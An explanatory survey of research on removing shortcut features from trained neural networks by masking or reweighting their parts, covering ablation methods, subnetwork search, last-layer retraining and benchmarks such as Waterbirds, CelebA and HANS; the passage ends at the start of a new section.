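# Separating reasoning from statistical shortcuts in neural networks by masking or reweighting their parts

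## What is being separated, and what a mask does

A neural network computes an answer by passing numbers through layers of adjustable weights. Training adjusts those weights until the network answers correctly on a large set of examples. Because training checks only the answers, a network can score well by relying on features that tend to accompany the right answer, even if they have no bearing on the problem. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

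Many remedies for shortcuts change the training, using new data or weighting the examples differently. Other methods start from a trained network and try to switch off the parts that carry the shortcut while leaving the rest alone. A mask gives each part a multiplier, 0 to remove it or 1 to keep it, and the parts that remain form a subnetwork. Reweighting allows other multipliers or refits how the network combines its features. Both masking and reweighting rely on the shortcut and the proper solution being in different parts of the network, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

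*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives a small example from language models, which predict the next word. Suppose a passage has already mentioned Mary and then reads "John gave a book to". Because "to the" is so common in English, a model that relies only on counts of word pairs will predict "the", while a model that uses the passage will prefer "Mary". This is a conflict example, a test item on which the shortcut feature and the core feature point to different answers. Conflict examples matter because wherever the two features agree, a network that follows the shortcut gives the same output as one that solves the problem, so nobody can tell them apart by their outputs.

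### Reasoning and correlation, as the studies define them

Much of this literature uses "reasoning" in a weak sense. Chen and colleagues define in-context reasoning as any prediction that depends on several tokens (words or pieces of words), which may be far apart in the text. Copying Mary's name is an example. They contrast this with distributional associations, which are predictions that need only the last token, such as "the" after "to". They acknowledge that reasoning and memorization are hard to separate and that their distinction is a simplification.

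Whether a prediction counts as reasoning depends on how a study defines the term. Chen and colleagues, for example, count completing "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" with "Dutch" as reasoning, because the model must combine the man's name with the relation, whereas the last word alone would suggest "the". Most people would call this remembering a fact, and a study that contrasts reasoning with recall would classify it as recall.

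Researchers who study image classifiers speak of features instead. The running example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, is a set of bird photographs that a network must sort into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the network can do well by using the background. The bird's appearance is the core feature and the background is the shortcut feature; a landbird photographed over water is a conflict example. The survey also notes that if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction. Which feature is the shortcut depends on what the user wants, so examining the weights alone can't identify it.

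Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, describe a spurious feature as one that correlates with the label but has no causal relation to it, such as the desert behind a camel. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find that the field has no agreed definition of a shortcut and list three competing ones: a feature that fails when the data shift, a non-causal feature, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. They also offer their own formal definition for two-class problems.

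They define a core feature as one that takes the same value on two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same true label. A feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature. To compare features A and B, they take the pairs of inputs that differ in A but share B. Each pair scores 1 if the network gives both inputs the same answer and 0 otherwise, minus 1 if the two inputs have the same true label. S_A is the average of these scores, and S_B is the same average over pairs that differ in B but share A. A low S_A means that when A differs, the network gives different answers to inputs with the same label. A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A is smaller than S_B, and the shortcut bias is (S_B − S_A)/2, which runs from 0 to 1.

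This is the most exact definition available, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists and the network's accuracy is strictly between zero and perfect, then some shortcut feature exists relative to it. Nearly every real network therefore has shortcuts in this sense, including networks whose errors have no interesting pattern. For practical purposes, a shortcut should also be something that somebody can name and that is easy to learn. In a data set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, Li and colleagues found that the network learned the color almost at once and the digit only later.

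Research on memorization makes another distinction, between solving a new problem and reciting training text. A result about one of these contrasts does not necessarily apply to the others. A mask that stops a model from predicting "the" after "to" may not reduce a classifier's reliance on water backgrounds or a model's recitation of training text.

### The parts that a mask can act on

Current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel: each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. If r is the stream, a the output of a layer's attention and m the output of its feed-forward layer, then each layer performs

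r_new = r_old + a + m.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, process each position separately. Masking is convenient because the model adds their outputs together, so one can delete a single term and let the rest of the model run.

A mask can act on units of different sizes. The smallest is a single weight, which is one entry in a matrix. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden activations inside a feed-forward layer, and removing it cancels the effect of every weight that leads out of it. An attention head is much larger, and a whole feed-forward layer is larger still. Smaller units are more numerous, and each extra unit doubles the number of possible masks. The models Li and Subramani studied had between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

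Other units don't correspond to any item in the architecture. Singular value decomposition rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called singular components, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. Low-rank truncation is a mask over these components that keeps the largest and drops the rest. Another option is to sort the pieces of a matrix by loss curvature, which is how fast the slope of the model's error changes as the weights move in a given direction. A unit can also be a direction d in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of coordinates. If d has length 1, replacing an activation x with x − (x·d)d removes the part of x that lies along d. Adding or removing a direction while the model runs is called steering.

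### How to learn a mask

There are too many possible masks to try them all, so researchers train the mask much as they would train a network. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) described this method in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, and Le and colleagues, among others, later used it to remove shortcuts.

Freeze all the weights. Give each weight wᵢ a score lᵢ, and turn the score into a probability of keeping the weight with the sigmoid function, σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)). Csordás and colleagues start every keep-probability at 0.9, so that the network initially works almost as before. Then draw a random 0 or 1 for each weight according to its probability, multiply, run the masked network on the task, and adjust the scores to reduce

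task loss + α · (sum of the scores lᵢ).

The penalty lowers every score, so a weight is kept only if training on the task raises its score enough to offset the penalty. At the end, weights with a keep-probability above 0.5 get a 1 and all others get a 0. Csordás and colleagues found that the probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1 by then, so applying the threshold changes little.

Adjusting the scores is difficult because gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a score moves slightly. A 0-or-1 choice stays constant as the score moves, except where it jumps from one value to the other. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere but at the jump, where it is undefined, and a zero slope does not indicate which way to adjust the score.

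Two tricks get around this. The first makes the random draw a smooth function of the score. With U₁ and U₂ random numbers between 0 and 1, compute

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ),

where the temperature τ controls how sharply s leans to 0 or 1. All the randomness now sits in U₁ and U₂, and s itself varies smoothly with l. Rounding s at 0.5 gives a 1 with probability exactly σ(l). The other trick, the straight-through estimator, is a deliberate bit of cheating: the network runs with the rounded value, and the gradient calculation pretends that the rounding never happened. If g is the gradient of the task loss with respect to the masked weight, the gradient for the score comes out as g·w·s(1 − s)/τ + α. The score goes up when keeping the weight lowers the loss by enough to beat α, and otherwise it sinks. Because one draw gives a noisy estimate, Csordás and colleagues typically sample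 four to eight masks per batch.

Later versions change the details. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) stretches the smooth variable to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips it back to the range 0 to 1, so that exact zeros and ones occur during training. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same construction with a penalty on the number of non-zero multipliers. *Break It Down* (2023) replaces the random method with a deterministic one, continuous sparsification, because it had pruned better in earlier tests. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, apply a hard step function to each score and use the slope of a sigmoid as the gradient. Their masks were far smaller than those made by ranking parts by estimated importance. They also retuned the settings for every combination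 of model and task, at 256 pruning runs each, which suggests that the procedure is sensitive to its settings.

Nothing in the basic recipe makes the mask exclude shortcuts. If the task loss is computed on ordinary training data, the shortcut still predicts the answer, and a penalty on size may favor it when it takes fewer weights to compute. Excluding the shortcut requires something else, such as conflict examples or a different loss. Le and colleagues keep the frozen weights, the 0.9 starting point and the 0.5 threshold from Csordás and colleagues but use a different loss.

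Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the neurons and heads that a language model uses to produce one fact in one question format. Their loss favors a mask when removing the selected parts destroys that answer, when those parts alone can restore it after the prompt has lost the fact's subject, and when other facts and other formats survive. Another term keeps the selection small. In one set of results, on countries' official languages, removing the selected parts cut target accuracy by 29% to 89% of its starting level and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%.

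A mask can cleanly separate two groups of weights that do the same kind of computation. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do two additions, a + b and c + d, each modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs. They learned a mask for the first sum, then inverted it to remove every weight that sum had needed. Accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%. The network had learned the same operation twice, and the mask separated the two copies by which inputs and outputs they used.

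### What to put in place of a removed part

Ablation means removing a part's contribution and measuring the effect. The obvious way is to set the part's output to zero. Elhelo and colleagues point out that zeroing a neuron's activation amounts to zeroing its weights. However, the later layers still receive the zero as an input, and it may be a value they never received from that part before.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes several ways to replace a part's output. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output. Resample ablation substitutes its output on another, randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation uses a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with different names. The paper proposes optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

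Replacing a part's output can hurt a model in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing gives the later layers a misleading value, one that either resembles some other input or clashes with everything else they receive. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the part mattered. For the median component of GPT-2-small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation. If these figures are right, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from spoofing, so a collapse in a model's reasoning after a head is zeroed is not enough to show that the head did any reasoning.

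The effect of setting a component to zero rather than to its mean activation depends on how far that mean is from zero, which may explain why studies disagree about the two methods. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing is too aggressive in transformers, and that a subnetwork needs more components to keep working under it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than the mean in image networks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods in seven language models on tests of grammar. In five of them, where average activations are close to zero, the damage from the two methods was almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero,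 the correlation was 0.541. In the same experiment, replacing the units identified as important for grammar with their means reduced performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for a control that did the same to random units.

A mask can also scale a component down instead of removing it. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) multiplies components of an image classifier by 0.5 and gets estimates of their importance close to those from zeroing. Unrestricted scaling is riskier. Csordás and colleagues restrict their masks to 0 or 1 because free multipliers could change the function that the network computes. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can hide superposition, the packing of several features into shared neurons.

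### A network with two units

Let the shortcut s and the core feature c each be +1 or −1, and let the right answer be c. A network has two hidden units,

h₁ = s + c and h₂ = s − c,

and its output is 1.5·h₁ + 0.5·h₂. Multiply that out and it equals 2s + c. The network answers +1 if the output is positive and −1 if it is negative. When s and c agree, the output is 3c and the answer is right. When they conflict, s = −c and the output is −c, which is wrong every time. On the measure of Li and colleagues the shortcut bias is 1, the maximum.

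Masking the shortcut does not produce correct answers on conflict examples, where h₁ is 0 and h₂ is −2c. Deleting h₁ leaves the output at −c, and deleting h₂ makes it 0, which is no answer. Softer multipliers don't help either. If h₁ is multiplied by any p ≥ 0 and h₂ by any q ≥ 0, the output is −q·c, which is wrong when q is positive and gives no answer when q = 0. Replacing a deleted unit with a constant gives the right answer on at most half of the conflict examples, if c is +1 as often as −1.

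If the network breaks ties at random, deleting h₂ raises its accuracy on conflict examples from 0% to 50% and doesn't change its accuracy on the others. The increase comes entirely from guessing on examples the network used to get wrong, though someone reading only the accuracy figures could mistake it for a large gain in reasoning.

Yet the hidden layer already contained the core feature. Replacing the output weights 1.5 and 0.5 with 0.5 and −0.5 gives an output of 0.5(s + c) − 0.5(s − c) = c, and the shortcut bias drops to 0. This requires a negative multiplier on h₂, which no mask allows. A mask does work if the hidden layer is described in the coordinates u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and u₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equal s and c. The output is then 2u₁ + u₂, and deleting u₁ leaves only c. Masking single weights also works if s and c enter the network separately. Cutting the two connections that carry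 s turns the units into c and −c, so the output is 1.5c − 0.5c = c.

So whether a mask can separate the two features depends on the basis, the coordinate system used for masking. A failed search over neurons doesn't show that the network lacks the core feature. Successfully refitting the output weights shows that the information was available, but not that some subnetwork was already using it to get the right answer.

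Real transformers are sensitive to the basis too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"), with everything else in the masked layers held at its average. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the hidden activations inside the feed-forward layers as when they used those layers' outputs. With a better method of scoring the units, about 200 neurons were nearly enough. They hypothesize that the hidden layer encourages features to line up with single coordinates because it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The output has no similar pressure, so a feature there can lie at any angle.

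The size of the masked parts matters as well as the angle. Li and Subramani ranked units by importance on six tasks in five models, then removed the important units that recurred across each task's examples. When the units were whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, a median of 88.6% of those important for one example belonged to the task's common set, under one of two scoring methods. But removing another task's set did almost as much harm as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under that method and 5.4 under the other. When the units were single neurons, the damage was far more specific to the task, but the recurring neurons covered only 3.9% of those important for a given example. None of the six tasks was built to pit a shortcut against a core feature, so the finding applies to shortcut masks only by analogy. It suggests that a coarse mask may remove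 components that every task needs, while a fine one may remove the shortcut in some examples but not others.

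## Image classifiers: finding subnetworks that ignore a misleading cue

Image classifiers are convenient for testing shortcut masks because researchers can build the shortcut into the data. They might color handwritten digits so that nearly every 7 in the training set is green, or paste photographs of birds onto backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat. They then build a test set in which color or background no longer predicts the label.

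The standard bird data set, Waterbirds, has four groups of images, one for each combination of bird and background. In the training set, the two groups in which bird and background match have 3,498 and 1,057 images, while the two groups of conflict examples have 184 and 56 (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). Another common data set, CelebA, consists of photographs of faces, and the network must decide whether the person has blond hair. Gender is the shortcut, because blond men make up only 1% of the images.

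Average accuracy hides failures on such small groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst. In the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network scored 98.1% on average on Waterbirds but 74.9% on its worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 46.9%. Both tasks have two classes, so guessing scores 50%. For tasks with more classes, many studies instead report balanced accuracy, measured on a test set where every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.

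### Better subnetworks inside biased networks

Most work on masks for this problem starts from a claim by Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, that even networks biased toward a shortcut contain unbiased subnetworks. They called this the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, after an earlier proposal that a large network contains a subnetwork that does well on data like the training data. Their version concerns data on which the shortcut stops working.

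Finding such a subnetwork takes information that a biased training set hardly contains. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) write in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* that the search needed enough known conflict examples. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) write in *SFP* that it relied on "fully exposed out-domain data", meaning images from the changed conditions. The claim is therefore about what a network contains, and doesn't help someone who has only the biased images. Under the definition that Wang and colleagues take from this work, researchers also retrain the winning subnetwork from scratch before judging it. A good score then shows that the kept connections can learn the task well, but not that they were already doing it before retraining.

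Zhang and colleagues also proposed a practical method, Modular Risk Minimization, which learns a mask from whatever data set is available. As Park and colleagues restate it, the method is the basic recipe of the previous section, with an ordinary classification loss and a penalty on size. Two later studies tested it on colored digits and got very different results. Wang and colleagues used two training sets in which 80% and 60% of the images had the matching color and the rest had random ones. Accuracy on randomly colored digits rose from 62.20% to 80.95%. Park and colleagues used training sets with between 0.5% and 5% conflict examples, and the method did not meaningfully improve accuracy. It scored 60.98% against 62.36% for ordinary training with 0.5% conflict examples, and 95.23% against 95.22% with 5%.

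The most likely explanation is that the first study had far more conflict examples, but that isn't the only factor. When Wang and colleagues used photographed objects in front of real scenes, with 90% and 70% matching between object and scene, the mask scored 26.74% and ordinary training scored 27.4%.

### Why the search keeps the shortcut

Park and colleagues explain the failure with a linear model. The label Y is +1 or −1. One core feature always equals Y, and each of D shortcut features equals Y with probability p, independently of the others. Training has given the core feature the weight w and the i-th shortcut feature the weight wᵢ, and αᵢ is the ratio wᵢ/w. A random mask keeps the core weight with probability π and the i-th shortcut weight with probability πᵢ. Their Theorem 1 puts the error on the training data at no more than

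2 · exp( −2 · (π + (2p − 1) · Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (4 · Σ αᵢ² + 1) ).

On test data the shortcut features are random, so p is 1/2, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, and the bound becomes

2 · exp( −2π² / (4 · Σ αᵢ² + 1) ).

When p is above 1/2, raising any πᵢ lowers the training bound, just as raising π does. Minimizing training loss therefore favors keeping every shortcut weight, even though these weights don't help at test time. The ratios αᵢ would shrink to zero with unlimited data and training time, but in finite time on strongly biased data they stay above some positive constant.

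For example, suppose there are three shortcut features with weights of 0.6 each, a core feature with a weight of 1, and p = 0.9. The full network errs only when all three shortcuts are wrong, which happens on 0.1% of training examples and 12.5% of test examples. If a mask deletes the core weight, the network follows the majority of the shortcuts, and its error is 2.8% in training and 50% at test. If the mask deletes the three shortcut weights instead, the error is zero in both. Error rates across the three networks therefore differ by less than three percentage points in training, but by as much as fifty at test.

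The theorem proves less than this example suggests, because it compares upper bounds, which may be far from the real errors. With the weights just given and π = 1, the test bound is 1.37, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The test bound also doesn't contain πᵢ, so it can't show that removing shortcut weights helps. The mask that keeps only the core weight fits the training data perfectly, but biased data makes wrong masks fit almost as well, which gives the search little basis for choosing the right one.

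Theorem 2 describes the effect of adding conflict examples. Suppose that a share φ of the data comes from a source where the shortcut features always disagree with the label. Each shortcut then agrees with the label with probability p(1 − φ), and the factor in the training bound changes from 2p − 1 to 2p(1 − φ) − 1. This factor reaches zero when φ = 1 − 1/(2p), and the training bound then equals the test bound. For p = 0.99, φ must be about 0.495, so nearly half of the data used in the mask search must come from the added source. Real data sets seldom have so many conflict examples, but one can sample the few that exist repeatedly.

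### Finding conflict examples without labels

Oversampling requires knowing which images are conflict examples. Group labels, which record the shortcut value of every image, would identify them, but these labels are expensive and can be made only after someone has noticed the shortcut. Park and colleagues instead infer the conflict examples from the mistakes of a helper network. They train it with the loss (1 − P^q)/q, where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. This loss gives more weight than the usual one to images that the network already classifies easily, which increases the network's dependence on the shortcut. They then treat the training images that the helper still gets wrong as conflict examples.

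The method first trains the main network as usual and then freezes its weights. Next it searches for a mask, sampling the presumed conflict examples more often than the others. A second term in the loss pulls the hidden representation of each conflict example toward those of other images in the same class, so that a 7 in the wrong color ends up near the other 7s. Once the mask is fixed, the method fine-tunes the surviving weights, which means training them further on the same losses.

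With 0.5% conflict examples, balanced accuracy on colored digits rose from 62.36% to 93.41%, while the best competing method reached 86.74%. A harder test used small photographs in which each class usually had its own kind of corruption, such as blur or fog, and accuracy rose from 22.02% to 35.90%. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 47.02% to 79.30%.

The mask improved results on both colored digits and CelebA, but most of the gain came from retraining the weights on better-chosen examples. Park and colleagues tested their method with and without the mask on colored digits with 1% conflict examples, using a weaker training procedure that started from 43.10%. Fine-tuning with both special losses and no mask reached 79.28%, and adding the mask raised this to 87.96%. On CelebA, the same comparison gave 67.85% without the mask and 79.30% with it.

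The method still works when many of its guesses about which images are conflict examples are wrong. On the corrupted photographs, with 1% conflict examples, about 86% of the flagged images were conflict examples. With a cruder detector, only about 20% were, and accuracy fell from 41.56% to 36.21%, still well above the 28.00% from ordinary training. The method works less well when the network makes very few errors on its training images. Le and colleagues reran it on networks that had fitted about 99% of their training images, and had to use earlier checkpoints to collect enough errors. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 73.2% on CelebA but fell from 74.9% to 66.4% on Waterbirds.

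Wang and colleagues treat an unusually low loss as a sign that the network is using the shortcut, because a biased network fits the images that agree with the shortcut faster than the others. During training they flag images whose loss is below a threshold and penalize the network's final feature maps for those images, which weakens the channels that respond to them. The penalty has to be mild because the flagged images also contain the digit or object that the network is supposed to recognize. According to their analysis, the penalty spares the core features as long as its strength stays below twice the current error in the feature maps.

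A low loss can also mean that an image is clear. The threshold formula uses the share of conflict examples in the data, which someone without group labels would have to estimate. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with the plain mask search, at 84.29% versus 80.95% on colored digits and 28.41% versus 26.74% on objects in scenes. Training on unbiased images alone gave 45.51% on objects in scenes. Because the pruning happens during training, these results don't show what an already trained network contains.

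Le and colleagues look for conflict examples by sorting the training images into eight clusters according to their activations in the last hidden layer, without using mistakes or losses. On CelebA, where the network was trained to predict hair color, the clusters matched gender slightly better than hair color: 97.32% of images belonged to the majority gender of their cluster, and 97.01% to its majority hair color. An image labeled blond in a cluster of mostly non-blond people is probably a conflict example. The researchers build a small training set that includes all such images and draws the rest evenly from the clusters. They train the mask with a loss that pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images in the same cluster.

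This raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. In a set of skin lesion photographs, nearly half of the benign cases showed a colored patch on the skin and none of the malignant cases did, so a network could use the patch to classify a lesion as benign. To test for this, the researchers digitally added patches to malignant images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.4% to 75.1%, although the mask search used no images of malignant lesions with patches. On CelebA, a single mask also helped with several shortcuts at once. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 91.0% on the smallest group defined by gender, and from 42.3% to 92.1% on the smallest group defined by beards.

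Le and colleagues conclude that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only the proper features. Their breakdown of the method on CelebA supports a weaker claim. The mask without fine-tuning scored 43.7% on the worst group, about the same as the original network. Fine-tuning the unmasked network on the selected images reached 78.9%, and combining the mask with fine-tuning reached 89.6%. But when the search for a mask used only the ordinary loss and the size penalty, the same fine-tuning left the worst group at 41.8%. A few rounds of training seem able to correct the network after a good mask, but a bad mask can remove parts that the training needs.

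The method also assumes that the shortcut separates the clusters. If the hidden layer grouped birds by species instead, the same loss would train the mask to remove differences between species, and the procedure has no step that would detect this.

### Masks that work without fine-tuning

Testing whether a network already contains the solution requires keeping its weights fixed. *Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) trains only the mask and does no fine-tuning afterwards. But it uses much more information about the shortcut. Every image has a shortcut label, and the mask is learned on balanced data, in which color does not predict the digit.

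They attach a small extra classifier, a probe, to the layer that feeds the network's final classifier, and train it to predict the shortcut. The mask is then adjusted to reduce

task loss + γ · I(b, b̂),

where b is the true shortcut value, b̂ is the probe's prediction, and I is the mutual information between them, which is zero when the prediction carries no information about the true value. The probe and the mask train in turn, so the probe keeps looking for whatever trace of the color remains. The coefficient γ sets the balance between the two aims. Settings up to 20 left digit accuracy above 97%, while a setting of 200 reduced it to 23.31%.

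The results depended heavily on how biased the original training data had been:

| Training images with the matching color | Full network | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.46% | 97.79% |
| 99.5% | 74.23% | 97.30% |
| 99.7% | 46.04% | 89.36% |
| 99.9% | 10.02% | 22.29% |

In the 99% case, the mask removed a little under half of the weights, and the probe's accuracy at predicting the color fell from 98.45% to 15.74% (chance is 10%). This is the best evidence in the group that an ordinary network can contain a working subnetwork that mostly ignores the shortcut. Nahon and colleagues generated 60,000 extra digits with random colors and trained the mask on 36,000 of them. The comparison with other methods is less informative because one could also have trained a new classifier on that many balanced images.

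Masks can create abilities that a network lacked, so the search might have used all this balanced data to build the digit classifier itself, but its failures are evidence against that. The search also had balanced images when it failed on the network trained at 99.9%. It reached only 46.39% on a network from the 99% setting that had made just ten passes through the training data. If the search could build a digit classifier from any set of weights, it should have succeeded in these cases too. Nahon and colleagues conclude that networks learn the color first and the digit later, so a subnetwork can be extracted only from a network that has trained long enough, on data with enough conflict examples, to have learned the digit.

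Removing a shortcut can also remove the ability to do the task. In one experiment, the left and right halves of the background had separate colors, each linked to the digit. The full network's accuracy was 100% when both colors matched the digit and 7.68% when neither did. After masking, these figures were 34.57% and 35.85%. The network's answers now hardly depended on color, and its accuracy on its worst group was much higher. But its average accuracy over the four combinations of matching and mismatched colors fell from 58.9% to 36.37%, because it had mostly stopped recognizing digits.

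### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues keep all of a network's features and change only the last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They replace these weights with new ones fitted by logistic regression on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. They repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, so the refit is partly a mask over features, but unlike a mask it can also enlarge a weight or reverse its sign.

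Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, which trains the entire network with group labels and focuses on the groups on which it performs worst, scored 91.4% and 88.9%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both data sets, to 94.2% and 91.3%, as expected when a network stops using a cue that works for most images.

The refit's success implies that, as with the two-unit network earlier, the core features were already present but the last layer gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly on a network trained without any conflict examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% on images of the same kinds of birds against plain gray, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds.

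That network had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and may have learned to recognize birds there. A second experiment used networks with no earlier training. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture that determined the label. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. Logistic regression on the hidden features still recovered the lower picture accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of training images, logistic regression recovered all three kinds of picture. In these tests, networks failed to learn the core feature only when the shortcut was perfect and the core feature was much harder to learn.

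Nahon and colleagues infer from their failed masks at 99.9% that the network had never learned the digit. In a separate test on colored digits, however, Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the digit almost perfectly from networks whose worst-group accuracy was 0%. The two studies used different networks and data, so this doesn't refute the inference, but refitting the last layer would have been a useful way to check it.

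Refitting only the last layer also has limits. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Some of the preference for texture is evidently in the features themselves, which refitting the last layer doesn't change.

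Later work has tried to do without the balanced data. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refit the last layer with extra weight on images that the original network predicts poorly, so its errors again substitute for group labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (2025) examines why refitting can help even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. Its experiments did not support one proposed reason, that fresh images counteract neural collapse, the tendency of a network late in training to give all images of a class nearly the same features. Li and colleagues (2026) added the formal measure of shortcut bias described earlier, though it also requires someone to name the features to compare.

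Le and colleagues compared masks and refits starting from the same trained networks. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | What reveals the shortcut | CelebA | Waterbirds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 49.7% | 74.9% | 34.4% |
| Mask of Park and colleagues | Training errors | 73.2% | 66.4% | 45.1% |
| Mask of Le and colleagues | Clusters in the hidden layer | 89.7% | 82.5% | 75.1% |
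| Last-layer refit, images chosen by cluster | Clusters in the hidden layer | 67.7% | 75.5% | 48.8% |
| Last-layer refit of Kirichenko and colleagues | Group labels | 88.3% | 91.5% | 77.7% |

When group labels are available, the refit is far simpler than the best mask and does about as well on CelebA and better on the other two, though for the skin lesions it needed artificial images of the missing group. When the shortcut has to be inferred from clusters, the mask with fine-tuning is clearly better than a refit on the same images. Claims that a method needs no labels call for caution, especially on Waterbirds. Its validation set, the images reserved for tuning a method, shows each bird equally often on land and water, so a method that uses those images gets balanced data even without group labels. Le and colleagues cite 92.6% for a refit that balanced only the two classes but drew its images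 from that set, compared with their own 75.5% using training images.

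## Sentence inference: favouring syntax over word overlap

In natural language inference, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the doctor, but it doesn't imply the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". A classifier that only checks for shared words will wrongly label this pair "entailment", because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. To label it correctly, the classifier has to work out who paid whom.

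The word-overlap shortcut works well on MNLI, the usual training set for this task, which has 392,702 sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,419 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The answer was entailment in 2,158 of them and non-entailment in 261. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle those with a second shortcut about negation, so only 128 pairs clearly count against relying on word overlap.

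### The HANS test set

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set in which word overlap doesn't help predict the answer. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from thirty templates, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. Half of the pairs are entailments and half are conflict examples, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Some hypotheses rearrange the premise's words. Others copy a stretch of it ("The doctor near the actor danced", then "The actor danced") or a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", then "The artist slept"). The vocabulary keeps every sentence plausible, so a model can't rely on rejecting unlikely events. Sentence structure usually determines the answer, though a few templates depend on the meaning of one word. For example, "Certainly the lawyers resigned" implies that they resigned, but "Probably the lawyers resigned" does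 not.

BERT, a transformer that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on the entailments. On the conflict examples, it scored 16% when the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise, 4% when it copied a stretch of the premise and 16% when it copied a clause. When the subject and object had swapped places, it got every pair wrong. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but online workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and conflict examples (77%), so their errors don't seem to come from a word-overlap rule.

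BERT probably failed despite encoding the relevant syntax. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same model did well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to identify the subject. They argue that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use that information when judging inferences. If so, the network already contains the information it needs, and a mask might make the network rely on it.

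### Discounting what the shortcut can solve

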